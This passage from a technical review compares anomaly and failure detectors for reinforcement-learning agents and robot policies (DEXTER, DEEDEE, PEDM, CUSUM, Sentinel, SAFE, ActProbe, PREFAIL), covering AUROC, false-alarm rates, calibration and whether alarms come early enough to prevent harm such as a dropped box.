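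On the cart-and-pole task with correlated sensor noise, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, and PEDM's was between 0.51 and 0.62. With severe changes to the task's dynamics, PEDM did better, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

DEXTER's features are expensive. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 with two. One is the mean of the ten values in the window. The other is a similarity between the latest value x₁₀ and the earlier ones:

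k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = (x₁₀ − x₁)² + … + (x₁₀ − x₉)²

Here s and σ are constants, and the developers tune σ on extra episodes. k is highest when the signal is flat, and it drops when the latest value departs from the others. The mean responds to a lasting shift in level but ignores the order of the values, while k responds to changes in the signal's recent shape. As in DEXTER, an isolation forest scores each variable's features, and the detector averages the scores. The table gives average AUROC, calculated from the per-test results that Aljaafari and colleagues report.

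| Type of anomaly | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated sensor noise (12 tests) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Correlated disturbance of the dynamics (12 tests) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Changed mass, forces or actions (20 tests) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 6 of the 12 tests with sensor noise and in 10 of the 12 with correlated disturbances of the dynamics. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. Removing either of DEEDEE's two features made the results less reliable. PEDM's average in the last row does not show how much better it did than DEEDEE on the reaching arm. There it scored 0.95 or more against four of the five severe disturbances, and DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 against the same four.

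In 7 of 10 pairs of tests, DEEDEE's score was identical for the minor and severe versions of the same disturbance, although the severe one was far larger. That would be surprising if the score measured only the disturbance, so part of the score may come from something else that changes during an episode, such as how close the agent is to finishing its task.

Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions, which would be a handicap in the icy road example. The car's speed falls by 0.20 m/s at each step, as it would in an ordinary gentle slowdown, and this is abnormal only because the agent has commanded hard braking. At ten readings a second, a window of ten also takes a second to fill with braking data. By then the car is 6 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 13 m/s.

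### Access to the policy, and when to train

Müller and colleagues call a detector black-box if it uses only the states, actions and next states that the agent produces, and white-box if it can also use the policy network's internal activations. White-box access also lets developers add training objectives that make anomalies easier to detect, but a robot manufacturer may refuse to reveal its policy network because the network sets its product apart. The table shows what each detector needs and when it can first respond to an anomaly.

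| Detector | Data needed at each step | Access to the policy | Earliest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State distance, density, autoencoder | Current observation | None | Before the next action |
| Distance in feature space | Activations of the network | Internal | Before the next action |
| Action entropy | Action probabilities | Output probabilities | Before the next action |
| Ensemble disagreement | State and planned action | Planned action | Before the next action |
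| PEDM | State, action and next state | Chosen action | After one action |
| DEXTER, DEEDEE | Last ten observations | None | Usually after several actions |

White-box detectors do not necessarily have better information, because the policy may have learned to ignore the evidence, as in the forest fire example. A separate dynamics model avoids this problem but requires extra computation and training.

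Developers can train the detector along with the agent or afterwards. Training them together is harder because the policy and its features keep changing. Zhang and colleagues handled this by repeatedly re-estimating their detector from recent data. In the second half of training, the detector filtered outliers from new observations, and the agent learned only from the rest. This reduced the damage that corrupted observations did to learning, but the agent gets no practice with anything the detector wrongly rejects.

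Training the detector after the policy is simpler, and most of the detectors described here are trained that way. It requires extra runs of the finished policy, and Müller and colleagues point out that developers have to work out how many runs are enough. Haider and colleagues used 50 episodes per task, or between 7,500 and 50,000 steps.

These runs cover a narrower range of situations than the agent met in training, because they contain only what the finished policy does. Early in training, a driving agent may have drifted towards the kerb thousands of times and learned to steer back. The finished policy rarely drifts, so a detector fitted to its runs may raise an alarm at a drift that the agent can easily correct. Developers could reduce such false alarms by adding recordings from earlier in training, but the detector might then learn to treat bad driving as normal.

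PEDM works with any controller, but an updated policy may pass through states that the old one seldom visited, so developers should collect new runs and refit the detector with each release. In the irreversibility study, fitting PEDM in simulation took less than a minute per task. For a physical robot, collecting the runs would take most of the effort.

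## How detectors are tested: false alarms, delay and realistic anomalies

AUROC, the metric used in most of the comparisons so far, measures how well a detector ranks anomalous moments above normal ones. A detector on a working machine also needs a threshold, because it must decide at every moment whether to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies and catches them sooner, but also flags more normal moments.

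### False alarms by the hour

A detector that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it flags 1 percent of normal checks, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Few operators would keep responding to alarms that frequent.

Real anomalies are rare, so most flags can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose a detector checks an agent ten times a second, flags 95 percent of anomalous moments and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones. If a ten-hour shift contains one anomaly that lasts a minute, the detector raises 570 correct flags and about 3,600 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct.

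One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flags in a row. If successive checks were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the detector would raise roughly one false alarm a day. The earliest possible alarm would come after 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres. The delay is longer for faint anomalies, which push the score above the threshold only some of the time. If the score crosses the threshold on 70 percent of checks during an anomaly, three flags in a row take 0.6 seconds on average. At 30 percent, they take about 5 seconds, while a single flag takes a third of a second.

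But successive checks are not independent. A splash of water on a camera lens affects every image until it dries. Suppose the detector still flags 1 percent of normal moments overall, but each false flag has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The false flags then come in about 72 runs an hour, and 64 percent of those runs last at least three checks. That makes about 46 false alarms an hour, over a thousand times the figure for independent checks. Engineers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate of the complete rule on long recordings of normal operation.

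### Adding up weak evidence

Waiting for three flags discards information about how high each score was. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps it. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. It keeps a running total g of how far the scores e exceed their normal average ν:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

CUSUM subtracts a small slack k at every step so that ordinary fluctuations don't add up. It also takes the maximum with zero, which prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that would hide a later anomaly. The alarm sounds when g passes the alarm level h.

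The table shows a run in which scores are measured in standard deviations, with a normal average of 0, a slack of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5. An anomaly begins at step 4 and raises the average score to 1.5.

| Step | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 5.4 (alarm) |

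The alarm comes at the fifth anomalous score. A threshold of 3 on single scores would have missed all five.

Statisticians judge such rules by their average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. This average should be long in normal operation and short after a shift. The statistics program JMP gives the figures below for CUSUM at the same settings and for a Shewhart chart, an older method that tests each sample by itself.

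| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Samples until a signal, Shewhart chart | Samples until a signal, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms here and still detects each of these shifts sooner. At that rate, a production line sampled hourly would have a false alarm about every 19 days, but a robot that checks ten times a second would have one every 47 seconds.

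With a slack of 0.5 and independent, normally distributed scores, raising the alarm level h by one multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two samples to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. At ten checks a second, a level of 10 gives a false alarm about every two hours and a delay of 2 seconds. A level of 15 gives a false alarm about every 12 days and a delay of 3 seconds. Dependence between scores makes this calculation unreliable too. A harmless splash that raises the score by one standard deviation for ten seconds adds about 50 to the total, far above either level.

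Nasvytis and colleagues handle dependence by calibrating on whole episodes. They run the sum over normal episodes, record its highest value in each, and choose the alarm level that only 1 percent of episodes exceed. With episodes of 200 steps and ten checks a second, that would mean about two false alarms an hour. However, their pseudocode includes the reset to zero during operation but not during calibration. The reset can only raise the total, so a detector that follows the pseudocode could give false alarms in more than the intended 1 percent of normal episodes.

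They added this rule to both DEXTER and PEDM. When sensor noise on the cart-and-pole task became correlated over time, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm and PEDM took 79 to 199. PEDM was much faster at detecting severe changes to the same task's dynamics, taking 1 to 3 steps. On the reaching arm, PEDM had a high AUROC for severe disturbances but took 192 to 201 steps to detect three of them, about the length of an episode.

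### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* makes the stronger claim that conformal calibration can guarantee detection of a chosen share of anomalies. Its detector uses five autoencoders that reconstruct the agent's current state, given the previous one. The researchers run the trained policy in its training environment, collect the reconstruction errors, and set the threshold so that a chosen share δ of these normal errors lies below it. In operation, the detector raises an alarm if all five errors reach the threshold. The researchers say this guarantees detection of a share 1 − δ of anomalies.

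With δ = 0.05, the promised share is 95 percent. The argument needs these premises:

1. New normal errors are interchangeable with the calibration errors, so about 95 percent of them reach the threshold.
2. Anomalies produce errors at least as high as normal moments do, so at least 95 percent of their errors reach the threshold as well.
3. A rate that holds for each autoencoder also holds for all five together.

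Conformal prediction supports only the first premise, which concerns false alarms and implies that a single autoencoder would flag about 95 percent of normal moments. A detector that raised alarms at random 95 percent of the time would catch the same share of anomalies. To limit false alarms to about 1 percent for each autoencoder, an operator would need δ = 0.99, and the guarantee would then cover just 1 percent of anomalies. The researchers acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

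The second premise is plausible for many anomalies, but the calibration data cannot support it because they contain no anomalies. A delayed sensor could violate it, since its late readings still follow one another normally. The third premise is wrong in general. The five autoencoders are meant to reduce false alarms, but requiring all of them to agree also reduces detections. If each one independently flagged 95 percent of anomalies, all five would flag only about 77 percent.

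The detector had the highest overall AUROC on each of four simulated tasks (0.76 to 0.88). But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these results do not show whether the detector achieves the promised detection rate at any particular δ.

Successive moments are alike, which undermines the first premise. A thousand consecutive calibration errors may hold far less information than a thousand independent ones. If they all come from a drive in dry weather, the threshold may be useless in rain. The false alarm rate can also be correct on average but much too high in some conditions. Suppose heavy rain during one of 100 equally long drives pushes every score above the threshold, and the other 99 drives produce no flags. The detector flags 1 percent of normal moments, as intended, but it raises the alarm throughout the rainy drive.

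One fix is to compare whole episodes by their highest scores, because separate episodes are much closer to being interchangeable than successive moments are. This needs more data, since with n normal episodes the conformal formula (m + 1)/(n + 1) cannot give a value below 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1 percent false alarms per episode therefore requires at least 99 normal episodes, while 20 would allow a limit of about 5 percent.

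### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested every detector on the same simulated lunar lander. The agent observes eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires the left, main or right engine, or none. The agent trained for 210,000 steps and solves the task reliably.

All eight detectors learned from the same 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine anomalies, the researchers tested them on 20 flights in which the anomaly began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it. Five of the anomalies were faults added to recordings: random noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and delayed readings. The other four occurred during flight. One jammed an actuator, and another enlarged every change in the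 craft's state. A third enlarged these changes only when the agent fired the main engine, and the last enlarged them gradually over 200 steps.

The conventional test compares a detector's scores after the anomaly begins with its scores from earlier in the same flight. This gives some detectors a false advantage, because a flight changes even when nothing is wrong. As the craft nears the ground and its legs touch down, its next state becomes harder to predict and the score may rise. Mittag and colleagues measured the effect by labelling the last two thirds of faultless flights as anomalous. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.81 on these flights. Five other detectors, including PEDM, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

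Their solution is to compare scores at the same time step, for example step 300 of a faulty flight and step 300 of a clean flight that started from the same random seed. The normal rise affects both scores and largely cancels out. Under this comparison, Lyapunov divergence's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874. A detector in use has no clean flight to compare with, however, so a score that rises near the ground can still cause false alarms there.

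The table gives averages over the nine anomalies, with matched times for AUROC and the false alarm rate. The time-series detector summarises a rolling window of readings, much as DEXTER does.

| Detector | AUROC | Steps until the alarm (at most 334) | False alarm rate when catching 95% of anomalous moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
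| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

PEDM is the best at ranking anomalies above normal transitions, but it takes the longest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal transitions, so a single unusual transition could raise it. Most other detectors used a high percentile of the normal scores. The researchers counted a flight without an alarm as 334 steps, which further raises PEDM's average delay. When every movement became larger, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

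*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by the same researchers, set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores. PEDM then raised its alarm after 12.5 steps on average. In the first study, it had needed 115 steps even for the anomaly it caught soonest. The tasks and faults were different, but the threshold probably explains much of the improvement. With this threshold, PEDM also flagged about 5 percent of normal moments, or 1,800 an hour at ten checks a second. Flagging 5 percent of moments independently at random would produce a first alarm after about 20 steps, so chance probably accounts for some of PEDM's short delay.

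A short delay means little if the detector doesn't reliably score anomalous moments above normal ones. CUSUM had the shortest delay for the change that depended on the main engine, at 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. Its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the anomaly began.

The engine-dependent change and delayed readings were the hardest anomalies to detect. PEDM ranked best on both, with AUROCs of 0.636 and 0.697 respectively, but it never raised an alarm for the engine-dependent change before a flight ended. In the later study, most of the 15 detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on the lander's delayed readings. For action-dependent changes, no detector exceeded 0.65 on a simulated two-link pendulum, but ACTI reached 0.89 on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, compared with 0.60 for PEDM.

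### How realistic the anomalies are

Müller and colleagues' objection to the Atari tests was part of a wider complaint that researchers were testing detectors on artificial problems that were too easy. They criticised tests that turned images upside down, and they thought it unrealistic that an attacker could see inside the policy network and use that access to calculate misleading noise. They also reviewed a 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern with four sensor faults. They thought robust training could often handle three of these: random noise, readings at zero and readings multiplied by a constant. They found the fourth, noise that grows over time, more relevant because the world keeps changing.

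They asked for anomalies that belong to the environment, such as road workers or an unfamiliar traffic sign, and that nobody could specify beforehand. Another reinforcement learning agent might produce them. The attackers that beat KataGo come close to being such anomalies, but those experiments measured wins rather than detection.

Later benchmarks address part of the criticism. Aljaafari and colleagues describe how tests moved from simple noise to wind, altered gravity, corrupted actions and noise that is correlated over time. OOD-RL-Bench applies some faults during the flight, so the policy's reactions affect the data, and it reports the delay before each alarm. Matching times also removes an error that had made some detectors look better than they were.

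But all nine of its anomalies are still mathematical changes to the craft's readings or motion, each with an adjustable severity, rather than new objects or events like the moved shelf. The easiest to detect are random noise, zeroed readings and shuffled readings, which are also the closest to what Müller and colleagues criticised. On these three, time-series features had an AUROC of at least 0.998 and raised the alarm within a step. Without them, the features' average AUROC falls from 0.839 to about 0.76.

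An anomaly's severity affects detection as much as its type does. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 for larger movements came from a setting that made each change in the craft's state 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were only 15 percent larger than normal, its AUROC was 0.608, and catching 95 percent of anomalous moments meant flagging 70 percent of normal ones. Gradual wear, as in a car's brakes, would cause mild anomalies like these before severe ones.

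The later study improved the method by fixing the severity levels before running any detector, so the researchers could not choose levels that favoured one. It also required a higher setting to produce a larger effect, which removed 15 of the 54 combinations of task and anomaly. Delayed readings and action-dependent changes each failed this requirement in four of the six tasks, so the main averages exclude both. Three of the four remaining anomalies are edits to recordings.

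All of these tests run in simulation, with one fault at a time, starting at a step the researchers chose. In OOD-RL-Bench, two thirds of each 500-step flight is anomalous, whereas the anomaly in the ten-hour shift above lasts one minute in 600. Müller and colleagues accept that more realistic anomalies will make tests less general, because each field has its own. Recreating the shelf example would require a simulated warehouse with goods that can fall, and a carmaker could learn little from the results about how a detector would handle road workers.

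## Whether a warning comes in time to prevent harm

Detection delay runs from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. An operator who wants to prevent harm needs to know how much time is left after the alarm, which Haider and colleagues call the buffer time:

t_b = t_c − t_d

The harmful event occurs at time t_c and the alarm at time t_d. The fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of following its policy, needs time to take effect. The last useful moment is the latest time at which starting the fallback still prevents the harm.

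In the icy-road example, the dynamics detector's alarm has a buffer time of 1.4 seconds. The last useful moment for braking is 2.5 seconds before the brakes engage, so the alarm would need a buffer of about 4 seconds. Steering around the obstacle might still work when it is too late to brake, so the last useful moment depends on the fallback as well as the situation.

### A robot arm that drops boxes

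Haider and colleagues measured buffer times for a reinforcement learning policy that controls a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm picks up a box from a table and carries it to a target. The policy observes 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the target. In its training environment, the policy delivered the box in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped it dangerously.

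The researchers froze the policy, changed the environment in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted any fall of more than 10 centimetres, onto the table or the floor, as harmful.

| Change | Deliveries | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Drops that freezing the arm could prevent | Average buffer needed (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
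| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moves by itself at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

They fitted three detectors to 100 episodes from the unchanged environment: a nearest-neighbour detector, the dynamics-model detector PEDM, and an LSTM (a neural network with memory) that predicts the next several states from the sequence so far.

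The conventional test labels every step in a changed environment as anomalous. By that standard all three detectors did well, with an average AUROC of 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.90 for the other two. They scored at least 0.95 on the large box, the sphere and the moving box, but only 0.76 to 0.78 on the heavy box, probably because it looks like any other box until the arm tries to lift it.

### Replaying each drop

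A simulator can repeat an episode exactly, so the researchers could search for the last useful moment after the fact. For each episode with a drop, they proceeded as follows:

1. They restored the initial conditions and let the policy run until one step before the drop.
2. They froze the arm there, by moving none of its motors, and checked whether the box still dropped.
3. If it did, they repeated the episode and froze the arm one step earlier.
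4. They stopped when freezing prevented the drop, or when they reached the start of the episode.

To prevent a drop, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps beforehand, on average. Freezing could prevent 151 of the 198 drops. Of the other 47, 41 involved the moving box, where freezing could prevent only 27 of 68 drops. Haider and colleagues do not explain why, but the likely reason is that a frozen arm does nothing to stop the box, which slides across the table at 25 centimetres a second and can fall off the edge. Even an alarm at the first step would not have prevented those 41 drops, so preventing them would require a better fallback than freezing.

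The researchers then set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores in separate normal episodes. An alarm counted as a success only if it came early enough for freezing to work. Any alarm counted as false if the changed episode had no dangerous drop. The table gives averages over the five changes.

| Detector | AUROC for detecting the change | Drops flagged in time | Episodes without a drop that were flagged |
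|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| LSTM | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

These figures appear to be shares of all drops, including those that freezing could not prevent, so in one respect they understate the detectors' performance. Of the 151 preventable drops, nearest neighbour flagged about 60 percent in time, the LSTM 72 percent and PEDM 81 percent. PEDM caught all 51 preventable drops of the large box. Freezing could also have prevented all 30 drops of the heavy box, but PEDM caught only 13 of them.

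With the large box, the sphere and the moving box, PEDM raised an alarm in 98 to 100 percent of the episodes that had no drop. It correctly detected that something had changed, but its alarms gave almost no indication of whether the box would fall.

Some of the alarms may be due to chance. If a detector has an independent 1 percent chance of flagging each normal step, about 39 percent of normal 50-step episodes will contain an alarm. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged 40 percent of the heavy-box episodes that had no drop and caught 3 of the 30 drops in time, so it may hardly have responded to the weight.

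A needless alarm also does more harm under some changes than under others. The policy delivered the large box 14 times in 100. Freezing the arm in all 100 episodes would have prevented 51 dangerous drops and lost at most 14 deliveries, a trade many operators would accept. When the box started near the edge of the table, the policy delivered it 89 times. PEDM caught 9 of the 12 drops but also raised an alarm in 52 percent of the other episodes, most of which would have ended well.

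### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Three fifths of the changed episodes had no dangerous drop. Several research groups have therefore built detectors for task failure, so a robot that handles an unfamiliar box well sets off no alarm. Most of this work concerns robot arms trained to imitate human demonstrations.

Agia and colleagues designed one such detector, called Sentinel, for diffusion policies. These policies start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions, so they can produce several different plans for the same situation. The robot carries out the first part of a plan and then makes a new one, which overlaps with the rest of the old plan. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap to look for erratic behaviour:

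1. Each time the policy plans, it generates a whole batch of possible plans.
2. The detector measures the statistical distance D between the new batch and the previous one, over the time steps that both cover.
3. It adds up the distances since the start of the run: η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j.
4. It raises an alarm when η passes a level that 95 percent of successful runs stayed below.

A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will normally choose a side and keep to it. If its plans keep switching between left and right, η rises quickly. The comparison needs only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task or 10 for a real one.

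A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, the other half of Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the check on plans alone caught 44 percent of them and the combination caught 93 percent. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which the researchers consider acceptable for a stalled robot but would be far too slow for a falling box.

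Detectors that measure novelty can raise false alarms when a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions. In one simulated test, two robots had to close a box with unfamiliar dimensions, and the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with those of normal runs flagged every one of these successes as a failure. A detector that checked the policy's plans instead recognised 93 percent of the successes and caught 99 percent of the failures.

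In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful ones. Its alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run. The test had only 20 runs, so the true rates could be considerably worse. Sentinel's developers aim to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them, so it could score well here even if its alarms came too late to help.

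Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, took a route closer to novelty detection. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful demonstrations and treats anything unlike them as a likely failure. In its most reliable version, a network learns to convert the robot's observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Familiar observations become noise values near zero, and unfamiliar ones tend to land far away. The score is the squared distance from zero:

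z = ‖Z(o)‖²

Here Z(o) is the noise the network computes from the observation o. The threshold changes during a run, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be abnormal while it is still approaching. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the scores of a chosen share of successful runs, such as 95 percent, stay below it from start to finish.

The researchers tried several scores within this scheme. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes) of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended. However, they often coincided with the visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper, which is too late to protect a fragile part, though soon enough to save the rest of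 the job.

When the real robot was given a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, most scores with thresholds set in normal conditions flagged nearly every run, including successes. Such false alarms are a familiar weakness of novelty detection. Xu and colleagues suggest recalibrating with successful runs from each new setting, but such runs are not available for a setting that nobody foresaw.

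### Robots with many tasks

Both methods need calibration for each task. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer". Calibrating for each task is impractical for VLAs because they may receive an instruction that nobody has tested.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that the internal activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) differ between successful and failing runs in ways that are partly the same across tasks. Their detector, a small network, converts the activations from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. The researchers train it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and test it on others. It adds less than a millisecond per decision.

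On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE's best version had an average AUROC of 0.78 for separating failed runs from successful ones, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were so diverse that their failures had little in common. The calibrated thresholds also raised more false alarms than intended in three of their five test settings, because the scores on new tasks followed a different distribution.

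Some later detectors are designed to warn sooner. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the policy's actions, from which it calculates two signals. The first is the disagreement between overlapping plans, calculated from single plans instead of batches. The second is the size of the planned movements, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small network with a memory combines these signals with a description of the task. It too learns from both failed and successful runs. After a quarter of a run, ActProbe's AUROC on unseen simulated tasks averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a version of SAFE.

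The researchers then moved ActProbe from simulation to a real humanoid robot with two unseen tasks, picking up a pear and picking up a milk carton. It classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE. But always raising an alarm would have been right in some runs and never raising one in the rest, so one of these two rules would have been right in at least 12. The result favours ActProbe over the other detectors but gives no reason to rely on it in a new setting.

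The table compares the four detectors.

| Detector | Needs examples of failure | When alarms come | Real robot | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | No | As the failure occurs | All 10 failures caught, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | Needs successful runs of each task |
| FAIL-Detect | No | Often at the visible mistake | About 74% balanced accuracy | Needs successful runs of each task |
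| SAFE | Yes | At the mistake or sometimes before | AUROC of at most 0.64 on unseen tasks | AUROC 0.78 in simulation |
| ActProbe | Yes | Often before a visible mistake | 11 of 24 runs correct | AUROC 0.74 after a quarter of the run, in simulation |

The training labels may be part of the difficulty. SAFE and ActProbe learn from the outcome of the whole run, so the first seconds of a failed run count as failure even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector trained instead on the period just before a failure. At the same false alarm rate, it detected up to 30 percent more failures early than the strongest learned alternative. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose its response.

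*VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that needs no failure data, and a measure that scores detectors on both how accurate and how early their warnings are. *ReAP* (2026) describes a method that estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

These results apply only partly to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The box-carrying policy chooses one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans for Sentinel to compare. ActProbe can still be used because, for such policies, it compares each action with the previous one. ActProbe reached 0.74 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, a VLA that also outputs single actions. But reinforcement learning might teach a robot to move fast, and a detector that had learned to associate large movements with failure could then raise false alarms.

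Huang and colleagues also tried ActProbe during reinforcement learning. They tuned the robot model GR00T on one simulated task with PPO, a standard algorithm, and let the detector end attempts that it predicted would fail. The robot reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. A false alarm during training only discards one practice attempt, so this test is much more lenient than deployment would be.

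### Alarms measured against the last useful moment

Most scores for failure detectors measure accuracy but not whether a warning came early enough for someone to intervene. A detector can also score well just by tracking how long a run has lasted. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, successful runs end early and failed runs continue to the time limit. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found that just counting steps gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. A monitor that measured how long the arm had been stalled scored 0.98, but only 0.64 when *RESCUE* compared runs only over an early part. Gu and colleagues had avoided the problem by cutting all runs of a LIBERO task to the same length.

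Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, instead built the last moment when a warning is useful into the training data. Their robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at top speed, held only by friction. To find the last moment at which an emergency stop would keep the object on the tray, they replayed the movement and stopped it halfway to the fall. If the object still fell, they searched the earlier half, and otherwise the later half. Each replay halves the interval, so 64 candidate moments take 6 replays. They did the same on a real arm by repeating the movement.

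A network learned from these labels to produce a risk value, with 0.5 marking the last useful moment for an alarm. Late alarms counted as false. On the real arm, 90 to 94 percent of the network's alarms were both correct and in time, and it missed about 2 percent of failures. It also avoided stopping the arm too soon, since on average more than 90 percent of the time up to the last useful moment had passed before an alarm came. In one demonstration, an object would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second movement. The arm slowed down as the risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

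The same tests included ten variants of FAIL-Detect, all of which flagged every movement as a failure. PREFAIL's success is the best evidence here that a warning can come in time on a real machine, but the problem was narrow, with one object, one way to fail and many labelled examples of that failure. Developers of driverless cars have no such examples for situations that nobody foresaw.

In longer tasks, it is harder to judge whether a warning came in time, because a robot that has made a mistake may still recover. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) estimates the chance of recovery by resetting the simulator to a given moment and letting the policy continue four times with some randomness. The point of no return is the first tested moment after which the estimated chance of success stays at 10 percent or less, which with four attempts means that none succeeded. This estimate is rough,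 since all four attempts would fail about a third of the time even if the true chance of success were 25 percent.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 128,340 continuations. They called a moment recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least one half. One of their VLAs failed 66 times on a set of altered LIBERO tasks. When the policy continued unchanged, only 14 of those runs had a recoverable moment, and the last such moment typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot could also follow a short script, in which it paused, pulled back and tried again, 34 runs had one. The other 32 runs had no recoverable moment with either response, however early the alarm came.

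With the policy left running, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the cases where the two times could be compared. These late alarms do not by themselves show that the monitors are poor, because the useful window closes so early that a random alarm would be late about 73 percent of the time.

They also calculated how many false alarms would cancel out the time a detector saves if every alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. They measured time in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset. In 100 attempts by the same VLA, about 14 failed, and each failure wasted 0.23 resets. A perfect detector that stopped all of them at the first step would therefore save about 3.1 resets. Each false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, for the reset itself and the repeated work. The time saved would therefore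 be used up by 2.5 false alarms among the 86 successful attempts, a rate of 2.9 percent.

Real monitors did much worse than this ideal. The stalled-arm monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but on average at step 133, when little time remained to save. Its false alarm rate was 7 percent, and it needed a rate of 1 percent or lower to be worth using. A detector modelled on SAFE had a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms, but it gave 26.5 percent on new tasks. On the two strongest policies, no monitor did better than letting the robot run. On a weakened policy, which failed more often, a SAFE-style monitor gave a small benefit in three of six tests.

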